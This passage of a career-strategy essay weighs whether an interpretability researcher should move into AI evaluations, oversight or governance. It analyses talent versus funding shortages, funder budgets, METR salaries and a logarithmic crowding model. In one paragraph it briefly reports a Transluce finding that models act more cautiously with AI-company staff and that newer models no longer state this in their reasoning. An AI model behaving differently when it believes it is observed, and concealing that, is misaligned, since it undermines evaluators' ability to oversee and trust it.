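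Those interviews are three years old, and little has replaced them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites newer, unpublished data that point to a need for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators. The review expresses less certainty about governance than about any other kind of work it covers. Ruth could learn to combine technical and policy knowledge with some effort, but a few months at a government institute wouldn't make her an experienced political operator.

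### How interchangeable researchers are

Even if Ruth has every skill listed in a job advertisement, she may be much better at interpretability research than at evaluations. This is why Nanda warns that people are less interchangeable than talk of neglectedness suggests. He believes he would be much less effective in another field, even ignoring the knowledge he has built up in interpretability, because his way of thinking suits it so well.

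Rob Wiblin saw no obvious reason why someone would be very well suited to interpretability but not to control or scalable oversight, though he could see how someone might be good at microeconomics and bad at macroeconomics. He acknowledged that he might be too far from the field to see the differences. He also asked whether people of 19 or 20 differ much in which branch suits them.

Nanda said he had no experimental evidence. His impression was that his best trainees are far better than the merely decent ones, but that it is less clear how well the best trainees' ability would transfer, because that depends on what makes them good. Someone who is clever, driven and flexible could probably succeed almost anywhere. Someone whose strength is careful experimental science would also do well in control, but would have less of an advantage in much of machine learning. Others are excellent largely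 because they love interpretability.

This only partly answers Wiblin. Large differences in ability within interpretability don't show that the same people would rank differently in evaluations. Suppose an outstanding interpretability researcher does 10 units of good a year and a decent one does 3. If the difference comes from drive and intelligence, it will carry over to evaluations, and the outstanding researcher has reason to move even if work there is only modestly more valuable. If it comes entirely from a love of this kind of puzzle, the researcher would be only decent in evaluations, and work of the same quality would have to be worth more than three times as much there to justify the move. Nanda is well placed to judge how much his trainees differ, but he has seen most of them do only one kind of research.

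Cody Rushing's move from MATS to control work at Redwood Research shows that people trained in interpretability can move to other safety work. It is weaker evidence about someone like Ruth, who has specialised for years, because Nanda mentioned Rushing while explaining that he sends people elsewhere when they don't seem particularly specialised. Rushing also moved into control, where Nanda had heard that the habits of a good experimental scientist are very useful.

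The case for moving is therefore strongest for people who are early in their careers or have general strengths, and weakest for the few whose exceptional ability is specific to interpretability. Wiblin's doubt makes this hard to use as advice, since a 20-year-old may not know which group they belong to.

Nanda advises people to try more than one area and apply widely, because he thinks they are very bad at judging which area suits them. He would be sad if someone who could do solid interpretability work fell just short in control and had tried nothing else. Employers can help by letting applicants try the work. METR's general application form describes one to three work tests and, ideally, a trial of one to four weeks. On the earlier figures, Ruth would lose about 0.4 units of interpretability work during a four-week trial, which is little compared with the 3 units a year she would gain if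 most of her ability transferred.

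## Whether safety work is shorter of people or of money

Even if Ruth could learn the evaluation group's work, the group might have no money to pay her. Or it might have had the money for months without finding anyone suitable. People in the field call the first a funding constraint and the second a talent constraint. A group short of money loses little if Ruth stays in interpretability, because it will turn good applicants away anyway, but a group short of people may have to leave the post empty.

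### A test for the shortage

To tell whether an organisation is shorter of people or of money, it helps to ask its director how much money he would give up for one more suitable hire, and to compare that with what the hire costs. Asking him which he needs reveals little, because nearly every organisation would like more of both. Suppose Ruth would cost an evaluation group $450,000 a year, including her computing budget. If the director would rather lose $2 million in donations than lose Ruth, she is worth more than four times her cost, and the group is short of people. But if he has turned away three applicants as good as Ruth because he couldn't pay them, he would give up nothing beyond her cost, since he could hire one of them instead on the same terms. Another $450,000 would let him hire one of them, so in that case the group is short of money.

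Some people object that neither shortage should last, because people and money should be about equally scarce in a well-run field. Extra money and extra people each get more safety work done, unlike in a factory, where only speeding up the slowest machine raises output. Funders can also turn money into people by paying for training. Suppose it costs $200,000 to train a suitable evaluator, including spending on those who drop out, and each new evaluator is worth $1 million more than their pay. Sensible funders would then shift spending from research grants to training until an extra evaluator was worth only about $200,000 more than their pay.

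That is a good argument about a field that has had time to adjust. But suppose it takes five years to become good enough to supervise others. The number of supervisors in 2026 then depends on how many people had started by 2021, when the field was much smaller, and people who start now won't be ready until 2031. More money can't speed this up much, because beginners learn from existing supervisors, who are already scarce. Funders who expect very powerful AI by 2028 also have little reason to pay for supervisors who will be ready three years later. So a shortage of experienced people can last for years if funding grows quickly.

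### How fast the money has grown

Funding for AI safety work has grown very quickly. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (attracting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

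Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 paper that proposed debate. Redwood Research will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, will get $68 million over three years and roughly triple its capacity. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, 12 days after the first conversation, to start an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

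Other funders are growing too. The table gives rough estimates from summer 2026, along with the number of AI safety staff at each funder.

| Funder | What it does | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Funds most kinds of safety work | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Gives away money from its stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million | 2 |
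| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit funder | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Distributes Jaan Tallinn's donations | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Lightcone Commons | New fund with several donors | None | $20 million | 2 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Funds academic research | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |
| Manifund | Runs an open platform for quick grants | $6 million | $6 million | 1 |
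| BlueDot Impact | Trains newcomers and makes small grants | None | $4 million | 1 |

These funders together expect to give nearly $1.8 billion in 2026, compared with about $540 million in 2025. Both totals are rough. Coefficient Giving's figure for 2025 covers a different set of grants from its own total of $351 million. Longview's figure for 2026 is double what it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is a guess, and part of that money will go to biosecurity and to AI's effects on young people. Some grants also appear twice because funders give to one another.

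Money has almost certainly grown faster than the workforce. McAleese fitted a growth rate of 21% a year for technical safety staff, which would mean 46% more people in 2026 than in 2024. Coefficient Giving's commitments grew about sixfold over the same period, so the amount per researcher would have roughly quadrupled. Even if the workforce doubled, the amount per researcher would have tripled. Much of this money will be spent over several years, and some will pay for computing rather than salaries. The field may also have been very short of money in 2024, in which case some of the increase only made up for that shortage.

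### Too few people to give the money away

The shortage of people is easiest to see among funders. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate that there are only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. Based on the table's figures, Coefficient Giving will commit about $14 million per AI safety staff member this year, and Longview about $27 million.

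Coefficient Giving was advertising for more grantmakers in May 2026, and estimated that each new hire would direct over $30 million in their first year, perhaps more than $100 million. It said that if it hired one fewer, the money would usually "just sit in an account for another year". It often hires fewer people than it planned to, and it had extended the application deadline for this round because too few people had applied.

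A grantmaker is worth less than $30 million a year, though, because money that isn't spent this year can still be spent later. If waiting a year makes it a tenth less useful, the new grantmaker saves the equivalent of $3 million, which is still many times a normal salary. By the test above, the funders are clearly short of people.

A commenter on the advertisement asked how a funder with so much money could be struggling to spend it, and named five organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and MATS, that could each put another $10 million to good use. The commenter also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to look into such organisations, and moves millions of dollars that way.

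Coefficient Giving replied that a good organisation might still lack money for several reasons. It may want other funders so that it doesn't depend on one, and their money is scarcer. It may have worthwhile uses for more money that fall below Coefficient Giving's bar. It may have made bigger plans soon after its last grant, when nobody has time to assess it again. Or it may be waiting in the queue. In the last two cases, the organisation lacks money only because its funder has too few staff to assess it sooner.

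Filling this shortage doesn't necessarily mean hiring Ruth. Coefficient Giving says that generalist grantmaking posts often suit people straight out of university, and gave four examples of such hires who had moved large sums within 18 months. Another commenter noted that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. Coefficient Giving also wants more experienced people, partly to manage the young ones. But a grantmaker interviewed for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* thought that when an effective senior safety researcher becomes a grantmaker, the loss to research is usually huge and may outweigh the benefit.

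### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

Research organisations report a more specific shortage. In early 2024, yams (an online pseudonym), Jones and colleagues at MATS interviewed 31 researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and policy experts for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, which sorts safety researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results, usually within an existing research agenda. Connectors link theory to experiments and come up with new agendas. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful managing people and projects.

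The study's examples of iterators include Nanda and Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic. Ruth is also an iterator, the type most employers wanted in 2024. The safety teams at the big AI companies had long lists of experiments and too few experienced people to run them. Organisations with under ten staff also wanted iterators, but they were generally short of money. As organisations approached 20 staff, they badly needed amplifiers to manage everyone else.

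Hardly anyone wanted more connectors, although many MATS applicants hoped to become one. Most small organisations began with one connector's idea and needed people to work on it. One interviewee complained of the many "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

The study also helps explain why more money doesn't quickly produce more researchers. An iterator from outside the field can need six months or more of training. A connector takes much longer, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by doing it with others who are good at it, and those people have little time. Amplifiers are the exception, since ordinary workplaces produce many capable managers and some can move into safety without much background in it. About 18 months later, Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that amplifiers were the easiest gain for anyone trying to grow the field.

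At the end of 2025 MATS repeated the exercise with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who this time complained mainly about supervision. Many talented juniors were trying to enter the field, but each senior researcher could mentor only a few of them well. Organisations therefore hired almost nobody who would need much help, even when they had the money. They relied heavily on recommendations from researchers they trusted, because a bad hire would use up supervision they couldn't spare.

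AI tools were making this worse for juniors. Teams were starting to hand whole pieces of programming to AI agents, and experienced engineers were much better at noticing when the result was badly designed. Employers still preferred iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected to value connectors more within two years, as AI took over routine experiments, and to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. Ruth's speed at running experiments may therefore be worth less by the time she has retrained, though her judgment about which ones to run should keep its value.

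Neither study was a survey whose answers could be counted. MATS described the second, which included few people from governance, as a synthesis of impressions. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, the interviewer, John Teichman, said MATS hadn't formally checked, though the three types still seemed useful. MATS also trains juniors under senior mentors, so it would be quick to notice a shortage of mentors. The finding is still believable because it isn't especially convenient for a programme whose graduates are mostly juniors.

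### More than two thousand fellows

The supply of beginners has grown a lot. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train people for safety work, estimated in April 2026 that around 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year. A fellowship is a temporary training post, usually with a mentor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* uses the same estimate and reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

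There can't be permanent safety jobs for most of these people. MATS reports that 80% of its older alumni went on to work in AI safety. If the same were true of 2,000 fellows, 1,600 people would join a field in which McAleese counted about 1,100 technical and non-technical workers in September 2025. Some people do several fellowships in a row, so there are fewer fellows than places. But fellowships in general can't match MATS's rate unless the field more than doubles in a year.

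Yet many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Some of the empty places probably reflect high standards, but selection is also unreliable. Even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, and the staff of a programme with thousands of applicants can't spend long on each. Some employers MATS interviewed said that a three-month project was too short to show whether a fellow could work independently or only did well under close supervision. The field may therefore be turning away people it needs, and more money for careful selection would help.

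Kairos and Constellation think the field is relatively well supplied with researchers. In their experience, research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts, such as programme manager or chief of staff, often attract hundreds of applicants of whom five or fewer are qualified. They believe the field now gains less from each additional researcher, especially from those outside the top 10%. They published this while launching a residency for people in non-research roles, and they claimed only that such people are harder to find than researchers, not that they matter more.

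Some newer programmes are for experienced people. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists an Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, and a paid fellowship for senior security professionals that grew out of the Kairos and Constellation residency. Training does respond to the shortage, as expected from the argument about well-run fields. The security fellowship took about half a year to start, but finding out whether it produces people who can supervise others will take longer.

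### What METR pays

Coefficient Giving, MATS, Kairos and Constellation were all recruiting when they described a shortage of people. Pay is a useful check on such claims, because an organisation that has money but is short of people should offer higher pay.

METR fits that description. Beth Barnes told Business Insider that METR would ideally be many times larger and could raise the money, but there weren't enough suitable people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. METR had 35 staff by then, only four more than McAleese's count the year before. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage limited how many questions it could study, particularly about how models reason internally. Work on internal reasoning is much closer to Ruth's experience than most of the jobs METR advertises.

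In 2024 METR offered research scientists between $158,000 and $365,000 a year. In late 2025, its listing *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* offered $250,000 to $450,000, plus $21,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. By March 2026, its listing for a research post, *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), offered about $286,000 to $503,000. The bottom of the range had risen by about 80% in two years and the top by 38%.

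The jobs aren't identical, and the rise at the top of the range may be less dramatic than it looks, since METR had already advertised another technical post in 2024 at up to $555,000. The rise at the bottom matters more, because METR either now pays more for the same people or has stopped looking for less experienced ones, and both would fit a shortage of senior staff. Security specialists can earn more still. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a scornful blog post, quotes a range of $402,048 to $578,583 for a specialist in investigating cyberattacks. METR advertised that post in the same week it disclosed the theft of an access key, which someone had used to run up about $600,000 in computing charges over three weeks before anyone noticed.

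In an earlier appeal for donations, Barnes gave money a larger role, writing that METR's recruiting was "to some degree, constrained by our fundraising" because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. This is compatible with what she said in 2026. METR competes with those companies for the same people, so it needs more money each year to attract anyone, but past a certain point extra money doesn't produce more candidates.

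METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies, but its president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that its pay doesn't include shares. Shares can add a lot to pay at a company whose value is rising quickly. An interpretability startup such as Goodfire can also offer shares, though they may end up worthless. Governments pay far less. The UK's AI Security Institute pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000, well under the bottom of METR's salary range for research.

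Ruth's pay will therefore depend more on her type of employer than on her branch of safety work. If she moved from interpretability to evaluations within Anthropic, she could keep her shares. If she left for METR, she would stop earning shares, though her salary might hardly change. At the government institute, she would stop earning shares and her salary would fall. An interpretability researcher at a small nonprofit might get a large rise by joining METR.

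Some people move to METR anyway. In September, International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind had left to join METR, where they would investigate incidents in which AI systems stray from their instructions. Engels worked on both the Gemini probes and the DiffusionGemma study, so he has made almost the same move that Ruth is considering. Pay doesn't seem to have been the attraction. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton wrote that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety.

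These moves relieved METR's shortage without making the field any larger. Benton had led a safety team at Anthropic, and Anthropic now needs someone else to lead it. If funders raise salaries at nonprofits, they will mostly move experienced people between organizations rather than add new ones, at least for the first few years. That can still be worthwhile if those people do more good at METR than in their previous jobs.

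### Where money is still short

Coefficient Giving probably provides more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says the funder avoids whole categories of projects because of how it wants to position itself. Promising projects in those categories have to rely on a much smaller pool of money. Coefficient Giving also expects to keep rejecting good proposals so it can concentrate on its most important bets.

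METR can't accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies because it has to stay independent of them. Many people in the field expect those employees to become major donors, especially if Anthropic sells shares to the public, so METR may gain less from this new funding than the organizations it competes with for staff.

Small grants are also scarce. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000, has been distributing only about $3 million a year and warns of delays while it reorganises. With Manifund and BlueDot Impact included, the total is about $13 million, less than 1% of what the large funders expect to give in 2026. Coefficient Giving has also closed one of its open calls for proposals because its staff were busy looking for founders for projects it wants to exist. An interpretability researcher who needs $60,000 to spend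 six months trying oversight research may therefore find the field short of money, even though a much larger organisation can raise what it wants.

The shortage of senior researchers may result from an earlier shortage of money. Nobody can reliably tell which beginners will become excellent researchers, so the field has to support many of them for years to get a few. Suppose one beginner in 20 becomes an excellent senior researcher after five years, and each beginner costs $150,000 a year. One excellent researcher then costs $15 million to produce, minus the value of the work the others did in the meantime. At that price, everything Coefficient Giving committed to this work in 2024 would have paid for 11 excellent researchers. Funders can afford many more now, but the beginners they fund today won't be ready to supervise anyone this year.

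Some large organisations that MATS interviewed had enough money and supervisors to grow, but their internal rules didn't allow the team any more posts. If Ruth joins a team like that, she takes a place that somebody else would have filled, and if she leaves, the team can probably replace her quickly. Her choice matters less there than at METR, which would have hired both her and the other applicant if both were good enough.

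### Moving a beginner or a supervisor

There can be too many junior researchers and too few senior ones at the same time, because juniors need seniors to be useful. Suppose a junior researcher does 3 units of good a year with a supervisor and 1 without. A group whose supervisors are all busy gains 1 unit from hiring another junior, minus the work colleagues lose by helping the newcomer. If the group has six unsupervised juniors and hires someone who can supervise them all, it gains 12 units from the juniors, plus whatever the supervisor's own work adds. A group can therefore have a hundred applicants for its junior posts and still be badly short of people who can supervise them.

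Amir finished an interpretability fellowship last summer and is wondering whether to apply for evaluation jobs instead. If he gets one, he will probably displace someone nearly as good, and another former fellow will take the interpretability job he would have had. Neither field would gain or lose much, so his choice matters mainly to him. It would matter more to the fields if he is among the very best applicants, or if he would be happy to manage projects rather than run experiments. Some management jobs attract only a handful of applicants who understand the research as he does, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a good research manager needn't be a great researcher.

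Helen, by contrast, runs an interpretability team. She does 6 units of good a year through her own research and adds 12 by supervising six juniors, so the team loses 18 if she leaves and nobody can take over. Suppose work of the same quality is worth 1.6 times as much in evaluations, as it was for Ruth. If Helen is just as good at research and supervision there, and the evaluation group has six juniors who need a supervisor, she would do 28.8 units a year. That is a gain of 10.8, more than three times the 3 units Ruth would gain by moving.

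But Helen also has more to lose. If she is only half as good in evaluations, she will do 14.4 units there, and the move will lose 3.6 units a year. She is a good supervisor largely because she has a sense of which projects will work, but she built it up over years of interpretability research, and it may not carry over to evaluations. Before she moves, she should find out whether anyone on her team is ready to replace her. Nanda thinks the field needs people elsewhere, but if he left interpretability, the newcomers he would have taught would need another supervisor, and few are available.

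Ruth comes between the two. She can work without much help, which selective employers say they can't find, so her choice matters more than Amir's. She would make even more difference by supervising two or three juniors. At METR, or another group that can pay for juniors but has nobody to supervise them, that supervision could be worth more than her own experiments.

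## Where one more researcher adds the most

How much good Ruth would do in a group depends on how much its area matters, how much work other people have already put into it, and how much she would add. A group that is short of people will be keen to hire her even if she would do more good elsewhere. A small model can combine these three factors. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its inputs, but it helps show which disagreements change the answer.

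### A model of crowding

Suppose a research area contains 30 problems, all equally valuable to solve. Ten take a month of work each, ten take ten months each and ten take a hundred months each. If researchers start with the easiest, solving each batch of ten does as much good as solving the one before but takes ten times as much work. Returns like these are roughly logarithmic, which means every doubling of effort adds about the same benefit.

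Cotton-Barratt argues in *Areas of endeavour* that research fields tend to have logarithmic returns if their problems vary enormously in difficulty and the harder ones aren't generally more valuable. That argument is theoretical, but *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) points to supporting data on drug approvals, quality of life and the history of research.

If an area of importance *w* has *n* researchers and logarithmic returns, its total value is about *w* × ln *n*, and one more researcher adds about *w*/*n*. Someone who joins an area with 50 people therefore adds about twice as much as someone who joins an equally important area with 100. Importance here means the benefit from each proportional increase in effort, so an area where nobody knows how to make progress has a low *w*, however serious its problem.

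Strictly, *n* should measure all the work done in the area so far. Current staff numbers are a fair substitute only if the areas have grown at similar rates. If interpretability had built up 600 person-years of work and evaluations 300, a newcomer would add twice as much in evaluations, even if the two areas now had equal staff.

The logarithmic rule has other weaknesses. Cotton-Barratt warns that it can fail early in a field, and most areas of AI safety are young. It also fails when one discovery is worth far more than the rest, as a full understanding of an AI model might be. And returns fall more slowly than the rule predicts if researchers work on every problem at once instead of starting with the easiest. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples of this, doubling the effort divides the value of further work by about 1.4, rather than by 2 as the rule predicts.

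*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* offers a different family of curves, in which one more researcher adds *w*/*n*<sup>η</sup>. Setting η to 1 gives the logarithmic model, and a smaller η makes crowding matter less. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it used an η of 0.375 to model the returns to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. With that value, joining an area of 50 people is only 1.3 times as good as joining an area of 100. Nobody knows which value suits safety research, so it is worth trying both 1 and 0.375.

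### What the counts imply

Suppose interpretability and evaluations are equally important, and that what one more researcher adds is inversely proportional to the number of people in the field. The 2025 list of safety organisations has 122 people in interpretability and 100 in evaluations, so a researcher would add 22% more in evaluations. If an interpretability researcher spent one of her next five years retraining for evaluations, she would have four fifths of the time left. Four fifths of 1.22 is 0.98, so she would contribute about 2% less by switching. She would break even if retraining took just under 11 months.

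*How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts conference papers, and using that count leads to a very different result. If papers are the right measure of crowding, moving to evaluations makes Ruth's work twelve times as valuable, and still more than nine times after she loses a year. The table shows how the result changes with the count used. A figure above 1 favours evaluations.

| What is counted | Interpretability | Evaluations | Moving compared with staying | After losing one year in five |
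|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of safety organisations | 122 | 100 | 1.22 | 0.98 |
| The same, with 100 technical staff at the UK institute | 122 | 150 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| The same list without Anthropic, and with Transluce under evaluations | 67 | 115 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Arb Research's low estimates | 384 | 361 | 1.06 | 0.85 |
| Conference papers | 657 | 55 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| Conference papers, with red-teaming and scheming under evaluations | 657 | 375 | 1.75 | 1.40 |

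The twelvefold gain is hard to believe, because evaluators publish so much of their work outside conferences, and most of the gain disappears once red-teaming papers count as evaluations. The staff counts suit the model better, and they give results from a 42% loss to a 22% gain before any retraining. With η at 0.375, the 22% gain falls to 8%. The earlier example, in which Ruth did 5 units of good in interpretability and 8 in evaluations, assumed a gain of 60%. Crowding alone doesn't support a gain that large, so evaluations would also have to be more important, or the group would have to need her in particular.

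The case for oversight is much stronger. There are four interpretability papers for every oversight paper, and Arb Research's lowest estimate of the number of interpretability researchers is 4.8 times its highest estimate for oversight, although the oversight estimate leaves out debate. Even if the true number of oversight researchers is twice that estimate, moving would make Ruth's work 2.4 times as valuable, or 1.9 times if she loses a year to the move. If interpretability has only four times as many researchers as oversight and η is 0.375, the figures are 1.7 and 1.3. Oversight is the better choice in all these cases, as long as its problems are about as important and as open to progress as those of interpretability.

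For technical governance the model gives no answer, since nobody has counted the people who do it.

### Fit, replacements and supervision

So far the model treats researchers as identical. To allow for personal fit and retraining, Ruth can multiply four ratios:

value of moving ÷ value of staying = (*w* there ÷ *w* here) × (*n* here ÷ *n* there) × (her productivity there ÷ her productivity here) × share of her time left after retraining

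If crowding makes an additional researcher 22% more valuable in evaluations than in interpretability, an interpretability researcher who switches must be at least 82% as productive there to break even, before counting retraining. In oversight, with a fourfold advantage, 25% is enough. Evidence on skill transfer suggests that a good experimenter could reach 82% in ordinary evaluation research, though not necessarily in infrastructure or security.

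Replaceability can matter more than all of this. Suppose Ruth turns down the interpretability job and it goes to a runner-up who is 90% as productive and would otherwise have left safety research. Interpretability loses only a tenth of what she would have contributed. If the evaluation post would have stayed empty without her, evaluations gain her full contribution, and moving is worth about twelve times as much as staying. If the evaluation group also has such a runner-up, the ratio falls back to 1.22.

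Applicants for beginner positions are often close in ability. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, about 600 applicants for its empirical projects reached the third stage of selection in summer 2026, and the whole cohort had room for about 120 fellows. Many of those it rejected were probably almost as good as those it accepted. Posts that need several years of experience attract fewer applicants who are so closely matched.

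Newcomers also take up supervisors' time. MATS pairs about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors. Suppose a newcomer does 1 unit of good a year but takes up a tenth of the time of a supervisor who could otherwise do 6 units. The area then gains only 0.4 units. In a small area with few supervisors, this can cancel much of the advantage of having few researchers. If each unit of work in oversight is worth four times as much as in a bigger area, a newcomer to oversight who needs this much help adds only 1.6 times as much as a newcomer to the bigger area who needs hardly any.

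### Auditors by 31 December

Evaluations may soon need many more people. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised the White House that they will hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also aim to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place a month later. The promises are voluntary and include no deadline for finishing the audits. If each audit occupied ten technical people, the six companies would need 60, more than half the number of evaluators on the 2025 list.

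Qualified auditors may be hard to find. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team. If he is right, auditing a company that relies on interpretability requires someone who understands it.

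Krywko also describes a problem that might suit Ruth. In August, researchers at Transluce reported that leading models behave slightly differently depending on who they think is talking to them, and tend to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned this in their written reasoning, but newer ones no longer do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said the field doesn't really know how to solve this. Evaluators can't read a guess about the user that the model doesn't write down, so a probe or a steering vector is an obvious thing to try.

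But much of the new work may go to other kinds of firm. The White House accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that a good assessment needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and professional auditors, who know how to check governance, internal controls and evidence. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells AI audits, so she has an interest in who qualifies, but her division of the work sounds reasonable. A company can hire an established audit firm to check whether it follows its own safety procedures, and that firm won't need Ruth for most of the job.

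The safety groups also have political problems. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. Contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients. Critics of METR have pointed to its ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded and staffed much of AI safety, and to people connected with the companies it investigates. Curi mentions METR's recent hire from Anthropic in this context. If Ruth joined METR from an AI company, she would bring useful knowledge, but critics could cite her as another example of its ties to the companies.

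Evaluators already struggle to keep up, and a shortage of people is only part of the reason. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that, according to testers, they sometimes get days to study a new model when they used to get weeks. Bigger tests use more computing power, and testers often share a single connection to the model that limits how many requests they can send. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side".

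Hiring Ruth wouldn't fix that. If five evaluators already use every request the company allows, a sixth can read transcripts and design better tests, but she can't run more tests. She would add more at an evaluation group that has access to models but too few people to use it. She can find out which kind of group has offered her a job by asking what delayed its last three evaluations.

### New money for oversight

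In July 2025, Nanda worried that few people seemed excited about scalable oversight. He also told 80,000 Hours that which areas are neglected can change quite rapidly, and oversight has started to become less neglected. Geoffrey Irving's new organisation, Resolution, has $160 million to spend on alignment research. Import AI (2026) welcomed another independent alignment organisation, Sequent, arguing that better techniques are needed before AI systems start to improve themselves, and that an outside group can raise the alarm about the companies. Neither organisation works only on oversight. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also asks outside researchers for work on oversight through its Alignment Project, including tests of how well AI systems do research tasks that people can't evaluate.

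These are signs of demand, but they will also make the area more crowded. Suppose new organisations hire 100 oversight researchers and interpretability doesn't grow. By Arb Research's figures, the number of oversight researchers would rise from 80 to 180, and the advantage of joining them would fall from 4.8 to 2.1. People who move early therefore gain more, and someone who spends two years retraining may find the area much more crowded.

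### Researchers or advocates in governance

Some people in American AI policy think governance already has too many researchers and too few advocates, who meet politicians and officials to persuade them. One advocate estimated from the websites of US organisations that they employed about 203 full-time governance researchers and 56 full-time advocates. In the logarithmic model, if research and advocacy matter equally, one more advocate adds 3.6 times as much as one more researcher.

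The reasoning behind the estimate doesn't depend on that model. Policy research mostly does good by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are. A study that makes every advocate 1% more effective adds the equivalent of two advocates if there are 200, but only about half of one if there are 56. Much governance research also weighs broad types of policy or predicts future trends without commenting on any particular law, which makes it even harder for anyone in government to use.

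The person who made the estimate ran an advocacy group that most of the field's big funders had refused to support, so he had a personal stake in the conclusion. His arithmetic is still sensible, but his count leaves out government employees and technical safety researchers, and Ruth's offer is for a technical job in government. If advocates persuade a legislature to require companies to prove their models are safe, someone will have to check those proofs.

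There is some evidence that governments can't yet do this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 national security professionals in 2026, most of whom had worked on AI policy. According to Cybersecurity Dive, one of its main findings was that the US government can't verify what leading AI companies claim. The respondents also worried that officials depend so heavily on the industry's expertise that companies could shape the rules meant for them.

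Governance can be short of advocates and technical staff while having plenty of people who write policy papers, so this doesn't refute the argument for advocates. It does suggest Ruth should compare the institute's job with her other technical offers rather than with a think tank job. She could become an advocate, but she would have to be at least 28% as good at persuading politicians as she is at policy research for the 3.6 to work in her favour, and she has no particular reason to think she would be.

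### How experts rank the areas

The model assumed that all areas are equally important, and a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy gives some idea of how far experts disagree. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them rated only the areas they knew about. About half of these respondents were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or for nonprofits.

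Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The first, which measured importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion of damage. The second, which measured tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the 76 areas with enough answers by the product of their two average ratings.

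| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | People who rated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 2 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 3 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Evaluating cyberattack skills | 5 | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Finding hidden abilities | 6 | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
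| Testing and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7–8 |
| Controlling untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Debate | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6–7 |

Evaluations ranked very high, although some of their top rankings depend on very few raters. The three people who rated the importance of evaluating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks must have answered 5, 5 and 4. If one of the 5s had been a 3, the area would have dropped from second to fourteenth. The sixth-place ranking of finding hidden abilities is more reliable, because 16 people rated it and largely agreed.

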